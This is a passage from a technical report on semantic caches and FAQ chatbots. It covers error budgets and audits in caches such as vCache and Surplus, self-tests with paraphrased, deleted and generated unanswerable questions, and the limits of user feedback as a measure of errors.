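| 250 | 98% | 125 | 2.5 | 250 | 5 |
| 250 | 90% | 25 | 2.5 | 40 | 4 |
| All 1,000 | | 650 | 6 | 790 | 10 |

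Sharing the budget allows 140 more reuses but exposes some users to more risk. Under vCache's rule, nobody has more than a 1% chance of a wrong reused answer if the estimates are right, whereas everyone in the second group has a 2% chance with a shared budget.

A better match score can also increase reuse. In *MVR-cache*, Noshad, Zheng and Wu (2026) kept vCache's rule but compared prompts segment by segment. They report up to 37% more reuse than the best earlier method. When Cui and colleagues ran the MVR-cache software on search queries with a budget of 1%, it reused answers for 3.17% of queries, compared with 3.01% for vCache in the same software. Cui and colleagues' own cache, Surplus, which uses a shared budget, reused answers for 5.95%, compared with 2.87% for their version of vCache.

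### How Surplus spends and checks its budget

Surplus takes its name from the budget that vCache leaves unused. It keeps the usual embedding and nearest-neighbour search, and handles each question as follows:

1. It calculates a risk score, a cautious estimate of the chance that the nearest stored answer is wrong. Entries that the cache has found to be paraphrases form a cluster and share their records, so a new wording benefits from what the cache learned about older ones. If a cluster has too few records, the score comes from entries across the whole store with a similar number of correct records.
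2. It places the question in one of 48 risk bins, from lowest risk to highest. Some bins are open, which means that the cache may reuse answers for questions in them.
3. If the bin is closed, it calls the language model. The fresh answer shows whether the stored one would have been right, which gives the cache a label for that bin at no extra cost.
4. If the bin is open, it reuses the stored answer 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, chosen at random, it calls the model to check the stored answer. These calls are the audits.

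Every 100 questions, the cache works out how many bins it can afford to open. It multiplies the number of questions in each bin by the bin's estimated error rate, which gives most weight to recent labels. It then adds up the results, starting from the lowest-risk bin, and allows for the audited share. Let $E$ be the resulting error rate as a share of all questions, and $V$ its estimated variance. The cache keeps opening bins as long as

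$$E + 1.5\sqrt{V} \le 0.75 \, \delta \, g$$

The cache therefore aims for three quarters of the budget to leave a margin for uncertainty. It opens at most three more bins at a time but can close any number at once.

The factor $g$ comes from an error ledger, a running total of the wrong answers that the cache has probably delivered. Normally $g$ is 1. If the total exceeds three quarters of the budget accrued so far, $g$ falls, sometimes as low as 0.25, and bins close.

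The ledger needs an estimate of errors that nobody saw, because a user who gets a reused answer provides no label. The audits supply one. Let $\phi$ be the share of questions in open bins that the cache audits, and $A$ the number of wrong stored answers that the audits have found. The estimated number of wrong answers delivered is

$$W = \frac{1 - \phi}{\phi} A$$

With $\phi = 0.2$, each error found in an audit corresponds to about four that reached users. If 100 questions in open bins have a wrong stored answer, the cache will audit about 20 of them and deliver the wrong answer for the other 80 or so.

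The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is neither too high nor too low on average. When a question with a wrong stored answer arrives, the estimate has a 20% chance of rising by 4, and the true number of delivered errors has an 80% chance of rising by 1, so both have an expected increase of 0.8. This is true regardless of which question it is, what came before it or how good the risk score is, as long as the cache chooses audits at random, independently of everything else. A change in the questions or a deliberately unhelpful order therefore can't bias the estimate.

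### What audits can't promise

Cui and colleagues don't prove that Surplus will stay within its error budget. Its estimate of the errors is unbiased, but a single estimate can still be well off. With $\phi = 0.2$, the typical difference between the estimated and true number of delivered errors is twice the square root of the number of wrong stored answers in open bins. If there are 125 such answers, the cache delivers about 100 of them, and the estimate is typically off by about 22.

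The ledger can also be slow to react because it covers the cache's whole history. Suppose Surplus has handled 50,000 questions with a budget of 1%, so three quarters of the accrued budget is 375 errors. If Surplus has delivered only 250 errors, the next 125 won't lower $g$, even if they come in quick succession. Recent labels may close the bins sooner, since they also affect each bin's estimated error rate. But the budget is an average over the whole stream, so after a long period with few errors, Surplus can make many in a short time without exceeding it.

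*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows how harmful it can be to rely on past successes in a related setting, where language models reuse stored solutions while the underlying facts change. Some systems count a solution's successes and failures and drop it only when the failures catch up, so earlier successes can keep an outdated solution in use. In a replay with 156 outdated solutions, two such methods left about half in use at the end, compared with 2% for a method that weighted failures and successes to suit each solution.

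The paper also proves that, in its model, no fixed rule based only on an answer's own checks can keep the risk of trusting an outdated answer below 5% after every change in the facts, unless checks are so rare that answers hardly ever become trusted. Suppose a stored answer needs one more successful check to become trusted, and the facts then change without leaving any trace in the system's records. If the outdated answer is still right half the time, it has a 50% chance of passing that check and becoming trusted.

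A system can guarantee an error limit for each period if it can audit a sample of cases before it acts. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes software that decides which possible equipment failures in a power grid can go without a full simulation. The software has a complete list of cases for each period, checks a random sample, and skips the others only if the sample supports it. Its guarantee holds for each period regardless of what happened in earlier ones. A cache has to answer each question as it arrives, so it can't first check a sample of the day's questions.

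### How the caches performed

Cui and colleagues compared the caches on five streams with budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, which gives 15 test cells. They counted a budget as held only if no run exceeded it. Surplus held it in all 15 cells, and its worst error rate was 84% of the budget. The table shows the results for a budget of 1%. The columns for wrong answers follow from the published averages:

| Stream | vCache: questions with a reused answer | Budget used | Reused answers that were wrong | Surplus: questions with a reused answer | Budget used | Reused answers that were wrong |
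|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 16.4% | 12% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 52% | 2.0% |
| Classification prompts | 17.4% | 50% | 2.9% | 25.5% | 63% | 2.5% |
| Search queries | 3.5% | 41% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 66% | 9.6% |
| Classification prompts, sorted | 38.9% | 37% | 1.0% | 36.4% | 65% | 1.8% |
| Mixed prompts (Combo) | 7.6% | 41% | 5.4% | 9.5% | 64% | 6.7% |

On search queries, about one in ten reused answers was wrong, although both caches stayed well within a 1% error limit. That limit applies to errors as a share of all questions, and the caches reused few answers on search queries. An operator who wants reused answers to be reliable should therefore cap the share of those answers that are wrong.

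Surplus reused more answers than vCache on four of the five streams but slightly fewer on the sorted one. To find out what kept it within budget, the researchers removed parts of it. When they removed only one of the ledger and the free labels from closed bins, Surplus still held the budget on the streams they describe as drifting. When they removed both, its error rate reached 1.2 times the budget. When they kept the shared records but replaced the shared threshold with vCache's rule, the error rate reached 2.8 times the budget.

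The developers ran these tests on their own cache, and they took some care to be fair. They chose Surplus's settings on separate validation data and left them unchanged, and their version of vCache made the same decisions as the official software on every question of a check stream. But the tests provide little evidence about changing questions. Cui and colleagues describe two of the streams, the sorted prompts and Combo, as drifting. Schroeder and colleagues, who assembled Combo, say they shuffled it at random. That leaves only the sorted prompts with a clear change, and their order is artificial.

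### Agreement with the model is not truth

All these error rates depend on what counts as a right answer. vCache's guarantee limits how often the user gets an answer different from the one the language model would have given at that moment. If the model wrongly gives the Matterhorn as the tallest mountain in the Alps every time, the cache will record the stored answer as right.

Zhou and colleagues built a cache that follows vCache's published method and tested it with five small open-weight models on questions that took two to four steps through a database of facts. Depending on the model and settings, 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong when compared with the reference answers.

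Most of these errors came from the models rather than the cache. Without the cache, the models were right only 8% to 38% of the time, and adding it barely changed the best model's score, from 37.9% to 37.7%. The experiment also used a different embedding model and a rewritten version of the software, so the results aren't a direct test of the original. The error rates would be much lower with a stronger model or easier questions, but the cache would still reproduce whatever errors the model made.

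A user can get a false answer only if the model's fresh answer would have been false or the reused answer differs from it, so the overall error rate is at most the sum of these two rates. If the model is wrong on 5% of questions and the cache returns a different answer from the model's on at most 1%, at most 6% of all answers are false.

The same experiment shows why vCache needs its cautious estimates. Facts in the database changed during the test. With an error limit of 2%, vCache reused answers for 12% of the best model's questions. A version that made no allowance for uncertainty reused answers for 85%, and accuracy fell from 37.9% to 30.9%. This seven-point drop means that at least 7% of the answers differed from what the model would have said, more than three times the limit.

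Agreement with a language model may be a useless label for a library's FAQ chatbot. A model that has never seen the library's opening hours would have to guess them, and if it guessed wrong, the audit would count a librarian's correct entry as an error. The library would need to use a librarian's answers as the standard, so each audit would take staff time.

A language model can still help if it judges whether a stored answer suits the new question rather than writing a new one. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache at Apple that does this for stored answers that have already passed review. The judge checks that the new question has the same intent, names, dates and quantities as the stored question. In a sample of 100 borderline pairs, its judgment matched that of human reviewers on 99. The judge runs after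 the user has received an answer, so it causes no delay, but its approval only helps later users.

The labels in the public test collections aren't fully reliable either. For the search queries, Schroeder and colleagues had a small language model judge whether pairs of queries would get the same response, and merged linked pairs into groups. If the model links query A to B and B to C, then A and C end up in one group even if the model never compared them. Singh and colleagues found occasional inconsistencies when they checked some labels by hand. Cui and colleagues report that human reviewers applied a stricter standard than the labels for search queries, so a cache that stays within a 1% error limit according to the labels may exceed it when people judge the responses.

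The choice of label also greatly affects how often a cache can reuse answers. In the chat collection, two prompts count as equivalent if they are versions of the same original prompt. With these labels and an error budget of 1%, Surplus reused answers for 25.5% of the prompts and vCache for 16.4%. When a language model judged the answers instead, on one ordering of the same prompts, the rates were 4.8% and 3.0%. Both caches stayed within budget under either standard, but reuse was about four fifths lower under the stricter one.

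### A test that could settle the dispute

A convincing test would come from a team with no stake in any of the caches. The team would replay real questions in the order people asked them, over a period that includes natural changes, such as a new product, a revised policy or an exam season. The store would grow as it does in practice. The team would fix every setting before the replay and give each cache the same embedding model and the same number of labels.

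People would then check a random sample of the reused answers against a reliable source, without knowing which cache had delivered them. They would also record whether each answer agreed with the model's fresh one, to separate the cache's errors from the model's. A sample of 1,000 reused answers for each period would be large enough to be useful. If 10% were wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. If the cache reused answers for 10% of questions, then 1% of all questions would get a wrong reused answer, give or take 0.2 points.

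The team should report errors for each week and for the whole period, because an average can hide a burst of errors after a change. If a conformal threshold stayed within the error budget every week, an operator with similar questions could reasonably set the threshold in advance and skip the audits. If it went over budget after each change but Surplus recovered within days, the case for continual checking would be strong. If every cache went over budget in the first days after a change, the operator would need some warning of changes, such as a notice from the staff who revise the opening hours.

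## What a system can learn by testing itself

Before release, an operator has no live questions to audit, but can run two simple tests that need only the stored questions and their known answers. In a paraphrase test, the operator rewords each stored question and checks whether the system returns the answer stored with it. In a deletion test, the operator removes the matching entry and asks the question again. The system should then abstain, because the store no longer contains the answer.

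### Paraphrase and deletion tests

A language model can write the paraphrases. An operator who already has several wordings of each question can instead leave one out of the store and use it as the test question. With invented match scores and a threshold of 0.80, the library's four entries might produce these results:

| Paraphrase | Score against its own entry | Highest score against another entry | Result with the full store | Result with its own entry deleted |
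|---|---|---|---|---|
| What time do you shut on Thursdays? | 0.86 | 0.37 | Right | Abstains |
| Can I keep a book for longer? | 0.74 | 0.41 | Abstains | Abstains |
| How do I extend my library card? | 0.89 | 0.83 | Right | Wrong |
| Where can I reserve a room for group study? | 0.91 | 0.35 | Right | Abstains |

The second question shows the librarians that the loan entry needs another wording. The third shows that two entries are easy to confuse, because without the card entry the system gives instructions for renewing a loan. Deleting an entry doesn't change the scores of the others, so a single search gives both results, and the operator only has to look up the best match that has a different answer. The scores also help in choosing a threshold. At 0.85, the system would avoid the wrong answer and keep all three right ones.

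But with a threshold of 0.85, the Saturday visitor would still get the weekday closing time, because that question scored 0.93. The deletion test uses only questions already in the store, and the library has no entry about Saturdays. If it had one, deleting it would expose the problem. The test is also easiest to pass when the store is small and its entries are very different from each other. Nothing similar remains after the operator deletes an entry, so a good result doesn't show that the system can reject a question that resembles a stored one but needs a different answer.

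*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) describes a similar test for systems that write answers from retrieved documents. The test simulates a failed search by giving the language model five irrelevant documents, then checks whether the model says they don't contain the answer. An answer from memory counts as a failure, even if it is correct.

### Which problems a store can solve

The idea of deleting entries from a store to see what a system can no longer solve comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. Large stores of cases slowed these programs down, so their designers had to delete some. In *Remembering To Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) worked out which cases could be deleted while leaving a program able to solve every problem it could solve before.

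They defined the coverage of a case as the set of problems it can solve, which is different from the share of questions a system answers. The reachability of a problem is the set of cases that can solve it. Nobody can list every future problem, so Smyth and Keane treated the stored cases as a sample of them. For a store $C$ and a case $c$ in it,

$$\text{Coverage}(c) = \{c' \in C : c \text{ can solve } c'\}$$

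$$\text{Reachable}(c) = \{c' \in C : c' \text{ can solve } c\}$$

A case is pivotal if no other case can solve it. Cases that cover the same problems form a support group, and the program needs only one of them. In an FAQ store, one entry "solves" another if its answer satisfies the other's question. All four library entries are pivotal. If the librarians added a second wording of the weekday question, the two wordings would form a support group, and the operator would have to delete both before expecting the system to abstain.

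Smyth and Keane tried this on a program that estimated house prices. Its 50 cases could solve all 160 test problems. Twenty cases were pivotal and 25 belonged to seven support groups, so the 20 pivotal cases and one from each group would have been enough. The program then learned new cases, up to a limit of 75, after which it had to delete one for each it added. Random deletion reduced the share of solvable problems to 86%, and keeping the cases that saved the most time reduced it to 80%. Deleting redundant cases before pivotal ones kept it at 100%.

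They acknowledge that their method works only if the stored cases resemble future problems. Leake and Wilson objected in *Remembering Why to Remember* (2000) that the range of problems a store can solve may be a poor guide to performance when some problems are much more common than others. The difficulty is greater for a chatbot, because its store has no examples of the questions it doesn't cover and no record of how often people ask them.

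### How the mix of questions changes the error rate

A self-test can estimate how a system treats covered and uncovered questions separately. Suppose that at a given threshold, the system answers 90% of covered questions correctly and abstains on the rest, and that it wrongly answers 30% of uncovered questions. If $u$ is the share of live questions that are uncovered, the share of its answers that are wrong is

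$$\frac{0.3u}{0.3u + 0.9(1-u)}$$

The same system with the same threshold can therefore have very different error rates:

| Uncovered share of 1,000 live questions | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 30 | 160 | 4% |
| 25% | 675 | 75 | 250 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 400 | 25% |
| 60% | 360 | 180 | 460 | 33% |

In a test with one paraphrase and one deletion per entry, half of the questions are always uncovered, so the test would give an error rate of 25%. That figure depends on the test's design and predicts live use only if half of the live questions are also uncovered. The nuclear regulator's test set has the same limitation. Veselý and colleagues had no real user logs, so they chose to make a third of the generated questions unanswerable, and they warn that the set doesn't replace an evaluation with live questions.

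After release, the operator can estimate $u$, the share of live questions that are uncovered, without marking any answers. In this example, the system abstains on 10% of covered questions and 70% of uncovered ones, so its overall abstention rate is $0.1 + 0.6u$. If it abstains on 46% of live questions, $u$ is 60%. This works only if the 10% and 70% rates from the self-test also hold for live questions.

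### Checking generated entries before storing them

An operator can also test the entries themselves, which is especially useful if a program wrote them. Lewis and colleagues did this in 2021 when they built the store for RePAQ. Their software chose 10 million Wikipedia passages, picked out likely answers, and wrote 279 million questions to match. A second question-answering system then tried to answer each question. The researchers dropped every question-answer pair where the second system's answer differed from the original, which left about 65 million pairs.

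Earlier filters had shown the second system the passage from which the question came. Such a local filter can't catch a question like "Who won the final?", which is clear to someone with the passage and hopelessly vague to anyone else. Lewis and colleagues withheld the passage and made the second system search Wikipedia for itself, which they called global filtering. They compared the two filters on part of the data, using validation questions from Natural Questions:

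| Store | Size | Right answers, retriever only | Right answers with reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions written by people | 88 thousand | 27.9% | 31.8% |
| Generated pairs, unfiltered | 58.0 million | 21.6% | 30.6% |
| Generated pairs, local filter | 31.7 million | 28.3% | 34.9% |
| Generated pairs, global filter | 14.1 million | 38.6% | 44.3% |

The unfiltered store performed worse than one with less than 1/500 as many entries. Global filtering removed three quarters of the generated pairs and raised accuracy with reranking by almost 14 points. A vague or wrong entry can still be the closest match to a new question.

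The filter checks only whether two systems agree on an answer, so false answers can pass. When the researchers inspected 50 of the surviving questions, 82% were accurate and specific enough. Most of the others confused similar things. One question-answer pair gives "Ahmad Shah Bahadur" as the Mughal emperor at the battle of Lahore, apparently because both systems confused him with Ahmad Shah Abdali. Both the filter and the software that wrote the questions had learned from Natural Questions, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

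The filter also removes valid question-answer pairs when it can't answer the question, so a store built this way has the most gaps where the filter is weakest. The filter answered only 46% of Natural Questions and 53% of TriviaQA correctly, so it may have dropped many valid pairs. RePAQ still scored slightly higher than its filter on Natural Questions, perhaps because generated questions are often clearer than the ones people ask.

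### Writing questions the store can't answer

The deletion test can't produce the Saturday question, but a language model can. ELOQ, the collection of out-of-scope questions about news articles, shows how. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini carry out these steps for each article:

1. Extract a list of the main claims.
2. Hide a third of the claims and guess what they might have been from the remaining ones, without the article. Repeat this for each third of the list, over several rounds, so that the guesses move further from the original.
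3. Remove any guess that the article supports.
4. Turn each remaining guess into a question.
5. Remove any question that the article answers.

A model given the library's opening hours and loan rules might guess that the library closes at 6 p.m. on Saturdays. The guess is false, but it leads to the question "When does the library close on Saturdays?", which a real visitor might ask and the store doesn't answer. The whole collection of about 19,000 questions, including answerable ones, cost around $80 to generate.

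People checked 216 of the questions and found the wrong label on 11, or about 5%. If one in twenty "unanswerable" questions has an answer in the store, even a perfect system will appear to make errors, and an operator who allows only 1% errors can't tell these from real ones. ELOQ also checks each question only against its own article, but in an FAQ store, another entry might contain the answer.

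In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) check whether the wider collection answers each question. They gather recent articles on the same topics from outside the collection and have a model write questions that need facts from several passages, at least one of them from the new articles. They then search the original collection with each question and keep the question only if a model judges that the ten closest passages don't answer it. This check would miss any answer that the search fails to find.

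Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *CoverSynth*, start from a question the documents do answer and make one change. There are four kinds of change, shown here with library examples:

| Change | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about something the documents don't cover | When does the library close on Saturdays? | Abstain |
| Add a false claim | Why does the library close at 6 p.m. on weekdays? | Correct the claim |
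| Leave out a necessary detail | How do I renew? | Ask whether the visitor means a loan or a card |
| Make a reference ambiguous | I have a loan and a card. How do I renew it? | Ask which one |

For the first kind, the generator can change a question's person or thing, property, condition, time or scope. The library's near miss changes the time. The generator keeps a question only if one check confirms that it fails in the intended way and another searches the documents and finds no answer. This method is well suited to testing question-matching systems because it can produce near misses. Sharma and colleagues found that language models had particular difficulty recognising the last two kinds, incomplete and ambiguous questions. For these, an FAQ chatbot could show the closest entries and let the visitor choose.

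### Cheap and broad, or blind in the same places?

One reason to generate tests is that existing ones can miss many topics. Sharma and colleagues grouped the contents of five document collections by topic and found that existing test sets had no questions on 31% to 59% of the topics, while their generated sets missed 0% to 18%. Existing questions can also be too easy to help an operator choose between systems. In one collection of company policies, every system tested found all the necessary documents for 91% of the questions people had written, compared with 12% of the generated ones.

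GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote the questions and judged their meaning, so the same misunderstanding can affect both steps. Models also inferred the likely users from the documents, so the test may omit needs that can't be inferred from them.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares generated questions with real ones for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed to ask. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' averaged 6.8. For example, Gemini Notebook might generate a question about the administrative conditions for registering for the next semester, while a student wrote "Session end date?" ELOQ's questions are also too long, since its instructions set their length at 13 to 18 words.

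Every generated question had a source page, but 49% of the students' questions did not. Some depended on personal circumstances or live information such as timetable changes, and others were too ambiguous to match to one page. Not all of these were truly uncovered, since a clarifying question might have made some of them answerable. But if 49% of questions were uncovered in the earlier example, 24% of the system's answers would be wrong, and this generated test would not have detected those errors.

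Generating more questions wouldn't have helped much. A random sample of 165 generated questions already included 93% of the categories found in the full set of 1,851, and further questions mostly covered more pages on the same subjects. None of the 1,851 were about the academic calendar, which was the subject of 7.5% of the students' questions.

The researchers also tested three search methods, using the students' 165 questions that did have a source page. The table gives the share of questions for which the right page was among the top five:

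| Method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, with the ChromaDB database | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Embeddings, with the Qdrant database | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Embeddings and keywords, with Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |
| Always return the five most requested pages | 23.3% | 54.5% | – |

Kucia and Gawlik's conclusion that the generated questions reversed the ranking is too strong, because a difference of 1.8 points on 165 questions is only three questions. It is safer to say that the generated test favoured the slowest method, which had no measurable advantage on the students' questions. More worryingly, the last row shows that a program that ignored the question did as well as the best search method, because students kept asking about the same few pages.

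These were survey answers, and people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. But *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) also found that generated questions were too easy, and two of its four collections contained questions that users had put to working chatbots at the software company Pega. Systems consistently did worse on the questions people had written than on the generated ones.

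The generated questions were still useful for some comparisons. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. When they varied how many passages the system retrieved, tau averaged 0.67 to 0.84 on three common measures of answer quality. With four systems, a tau of 0.67 means that the two rankings disagreed on the order of one of the six pairs. When they varied the language model that wrote the answers, agreement was often low and sometimes negative. The researchers suggest that the style of the generated answers, which GPT-4o wrote, may have favoured some models. The real questions weren't a neutral standard, since experts had produced the Pega reference answers by editing a model's replies. The study also left out unanswerable questions.

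Results on unanswerable questions depend heavily on how the generator works. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) introduced UAEval4RAG, a tool that generates six kinds of unanswerable request for any collection of documents. Liu and colleagues compared its questions with their own. A system using GPT-4o responded acceptably to 67% of the UAEval4RAG questions but to only 24% of the new ones. It was clearly the best of three systems on the first set, but all three scored within five points of each other on the second. Liu and colleagues had deliberately made their questions harder, so the drop doesn't prove that either generator has a blind spot. But an operator who used only one generator would get a very different estimate of the system's ability to abstain depending on which one they used.

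Generated tests are good at finding faults. If a system gives the weekday closing time in reply to a generated question about Saturdays, the fault is real whoever wrote the question. A good result is weaker evidence, because the tests cover only the kinds of question the generator produced.

### Comparing self-tests with live questions

None of these studies measured how often a system wrongly answers real users' questions that its store doesn't cover, or whether a generated test would have predicted that rate. To find out, an operator could record the generated test's results before release and later draw a random sample of 1,000 questions from users. People would mark whether the store covers each question and whether the system answered it correctly.

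The operator should compare the rates for covered and uncovered questions separately, since the overall error rate also depends on the mix. Suppose the self-test gave the earlier figures of 90% and 30%, and 25% of live questions turn out to be uncovered. Several outcomes are possible:

| Covered questions answered correctly | Uncovered questions answered wrongly | Share of answers that are wrong | Likely explanation |
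|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 10% | The self-test was accurate and lacked only the mix |
| 70% | 30% | 12.5% | The paraphrases were too easy |
| 90% | 60% | 18% | The generator missed the kinds of uncovered question that cause false matches |

The sample would contain about 250 uncovered questions, so a rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about six points. That is precise enough to distinguish the first outcome from the third.

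The reviewers could measure the blind spot directly by checking whether each live false match has a generated question that tests the same distinction, such as weekdays versus Saturdays. If most have none, the generator is missing the distinctions that cause most live errors. Repeating the check with a second generator, built on a different company's model, would show whether the gaps are specific to one model or common to generated questions in general. If both generators miss the same errors, the operator has to collect real questions.

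Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before release. A sample of that size is enough to show that the generated questions are too long or omit a popular subject, but it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If half of 100 real questions are not covered, the true share could plausibly be from 40% to 60%. At the rates in the earlier example, between 18% and 33% of the system's answers would be wrong.

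## Whether user feedback corrects errors

Once a system is in use, people ask it questions that its designers did not foresee. At the Warsaw faculty, for example, students asked about the academic calendar, which none of the generated questions covered. If users also indicate when an answer is wrong, the operator can find errors without paying anyone to look for them.

User feedback can miss errors because people often ask questions when they don't know the answer. A visitor who asks when the library closes on Saturdays and is wrongly told "At 9 p.m." has no reason to doubt it and may click the thumbs-up. The librarians' records then show a good match, and any software that learns from those records will treat the false match as a success.

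### Signals and repairs

Users react to an answer in several ways, and each reaction suggests different repairs:

| What the visitor does | What the operator learns | Possible repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the answer as unhelpful | Something displeased the visitor | Check the entry, raise the threshold if most errors have low scores, or retrain |
| Writes a correction, such as "No, I meant Saturday" | Which detail the system missed | Add a pair, or split an entry that covers several cases |
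| Asks again in other words and accepts the new answer | The first wording may belong to the second entry | Add the first wording to that entry as a paraphrase |
| Asks for a person | The visitor still needs help | Store the librarian's reply as a new pair |

Splitting an entry helps when it gets both praise and complaints. If the weekday entry had originally read "When does the library close?", weekday visitors would approve of its answer and some Saturday visitors would come back to complain. Separate weekday and Saturday entries would give each group the right closing time.

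Raising the threshold is usually a poor way to fix a near miss. A threshold high enough to keep the help desk from answering the Saturday question would leave it answering only one of the library's ten test questions. Adding an entry for Saturdays fixes the error without changing the other answers.

User ratings are hard to interpret without explanations. *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (2022) describes a dataset in which people rated answers and explained their ratings. One person marked a correct answer as "could be improved" because its grammar was poor and it began with an unnecessary "yes". Without the explanation, an operator might have concluded that the answer did not match the question.

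Users' behaviour can be more informative than their ratings. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues studied machine translation on the shopping site eBay. Five-star ratings were too unreliable to improve the translations significantly, but feedback inferred from users' behaviour during a task did improve them.

People also volunteer feedback in conversation. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read conversations with language models and found explicit feedback in as many as 30% of them. They then used software to extract hundreds of thousands of examples from more than a million conversations. Training on these examples brought a model closer to human preferences, which is not the same as making it more accurate.

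Automatic repairs can turn an occasional error into a permanent one. Suppose the library has raised its threshold to 0.95, so the system abstains on the Saturday question. The visitor tries again with "What's your closing time?", gets the weekday answer and leaves. A program that treats this as a successful rephrasing would add "When does the library close on Saturdays?" to the weekday entry. The Saturday question would then match that entry with a score of 1, so the system would give the wrong answer at any threshold. A librarian who reads each proposed change would quickly catch the mistake.

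### What reports reveal and what they miss

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Users report 30% of the wrong answers and, by mistake or out of annoyance, 2% of the right ones:

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Right answers | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| All answers | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

Checking the answers that users report finds more errors than checking the same number at random. A librarian who checks all 48 reported answers finds 30 wrong ones, whereas 48 answers chosen at random would contain about five.

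User reports are a poor measure of how many errors a system makes. Users report 4.8% of the answers, less than half the true error rate of 10%. Checking the reports doesn't solve this. In 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong and users file 48 reports, 29 of them valid. If only 50 answers were wrong and users reported 58% of them, both counts of reports would be the same, so an operator could hardly tell the two systems apart. The lack of a report is also weak evidence that an answer is correct, since 7% of the unreported answers are wrong.

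Counting complaints can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose the librarians fix the 30 reported errors, and visitors ask the same 1,000 questions again and overlook the same 70 errors as before. Reports fall from 48 to about 19, a drop of 60%, but wrong answers fall by only 30%.

How many errors feedback corrects depends heavily on whether users miss errors at random. If 20 visitors ask the same question, get the same wrong answer and each have a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is over 99.9%. A single valid report can lead to a repair that helps everyone who asks later, so the librarians might still fix many of the 70 unreported errors. But if an error is hard to notice and each visitor has only a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report from the 20 is 18%.

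Near misses are likely to be the ones people overlook. Someone who asks about a dog and gets instructions for booking a study room can see at once that the answer is wrong. The Saturday visitor learns the truth only at a locked door and may never return to the chatbot to report it. The overall reporting rate of 30% could therefore hide a wide difference:

| Kind of wrong answer | Number | Share reported | Reported | Not reported |
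|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously off the subject | 40 | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| Near miss | 60 | 10% | 6 | 54 |

Under these assumptions, more than three quarters of the unreported errors are near misses, which a match score is also bad at catching.

Showing users the matched question would help them notice near misses, but not errors like the Matterhorn entry, where the question matches and the stored answer is false.

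### Questions on which the system abstained

Users can rate only the answers that the system shows them. If the library's threshold is 0.80, all its ratings are for matches that scored 0.80 or more. The librarians can use these ratings to judge the effect of raising the threshold to 0.85, since they have ratings for the answers that would be removed, but not the effect of lowering it to 0.70, since nobody has seen the answers that would be added. In the ten-question test, the match that scored 0.74 was right, but visitors couldn't have rated it because the system wouldn't have shown it to them.

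An operator who adjusts the threshold only in response to complaints will tend to raise it and seldom lower it. People do complain when a system won't answer, but the operator can't tell from the complaint whether the store held a suitable entry.

One remedy is to show a random sample of the withheld answers, labelled as possible matches. Suppose 400 questions a month score between 0.70 and 0.80, and the system shows the best match for a random 10% of them. A librarian checks those 40 matches and finds 26 right. Each checked match represents ten, so about 260 of the 400 would have been right and 140 wrong. This is a strong argument against lowering the threshold. The margin of error is 15 percentage points, so a closer decision would need a larger sample. If a wrong suggestion could do harm, the librarian can check the matches without showing them to users.

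Questions that the system hands to staff also provide evidence. A librarian's reply shows whether the store already contained the answer. If it did, the entry needs another wording. Otherwise, the store needs a new entry.

### Systems that learn from feedback

An operator can train a model on users' verdicts instead of repairing entries one by one. For a question-matching system, the natural choice is a reranker, which re-sorts the closest entries. *Using Interactive Feedback* trains one on people's ratings and explanations. Barz and Sonntag (2019), in *Incremental Improvement of a Question Answering System by Re-ranking Answer Candidates*, recommend re-sorting a system's ten best answers when retraining the system itself is impossible or too expensive.

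The best-documented experiments concern a related task, picking an answer out of a passage. *Learning from On-Line User Feedback in Neural Question Answering on the Web* (Kratzwald and Feuerriegel, 2019) is an early study. *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning* (Campos, Cho and colleagues, 2020) simulated user feedback by marking an answer correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer. *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) used a similar method with six collections of questions. *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the simulation with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

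The table gives a selection of results as F1, the measure of agreement with the reference answers, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Study | Starting system trained on | Questions with feedback | Feedback | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | A tenth of QuAC (conversations about Wikipedia) | The rest of QuAC | Simulated | 49.0 | 53.1 |
| Campos and colleagues | QuAC | Cooking questions from an online forum | Simulated | 39.8 | 49.7 |
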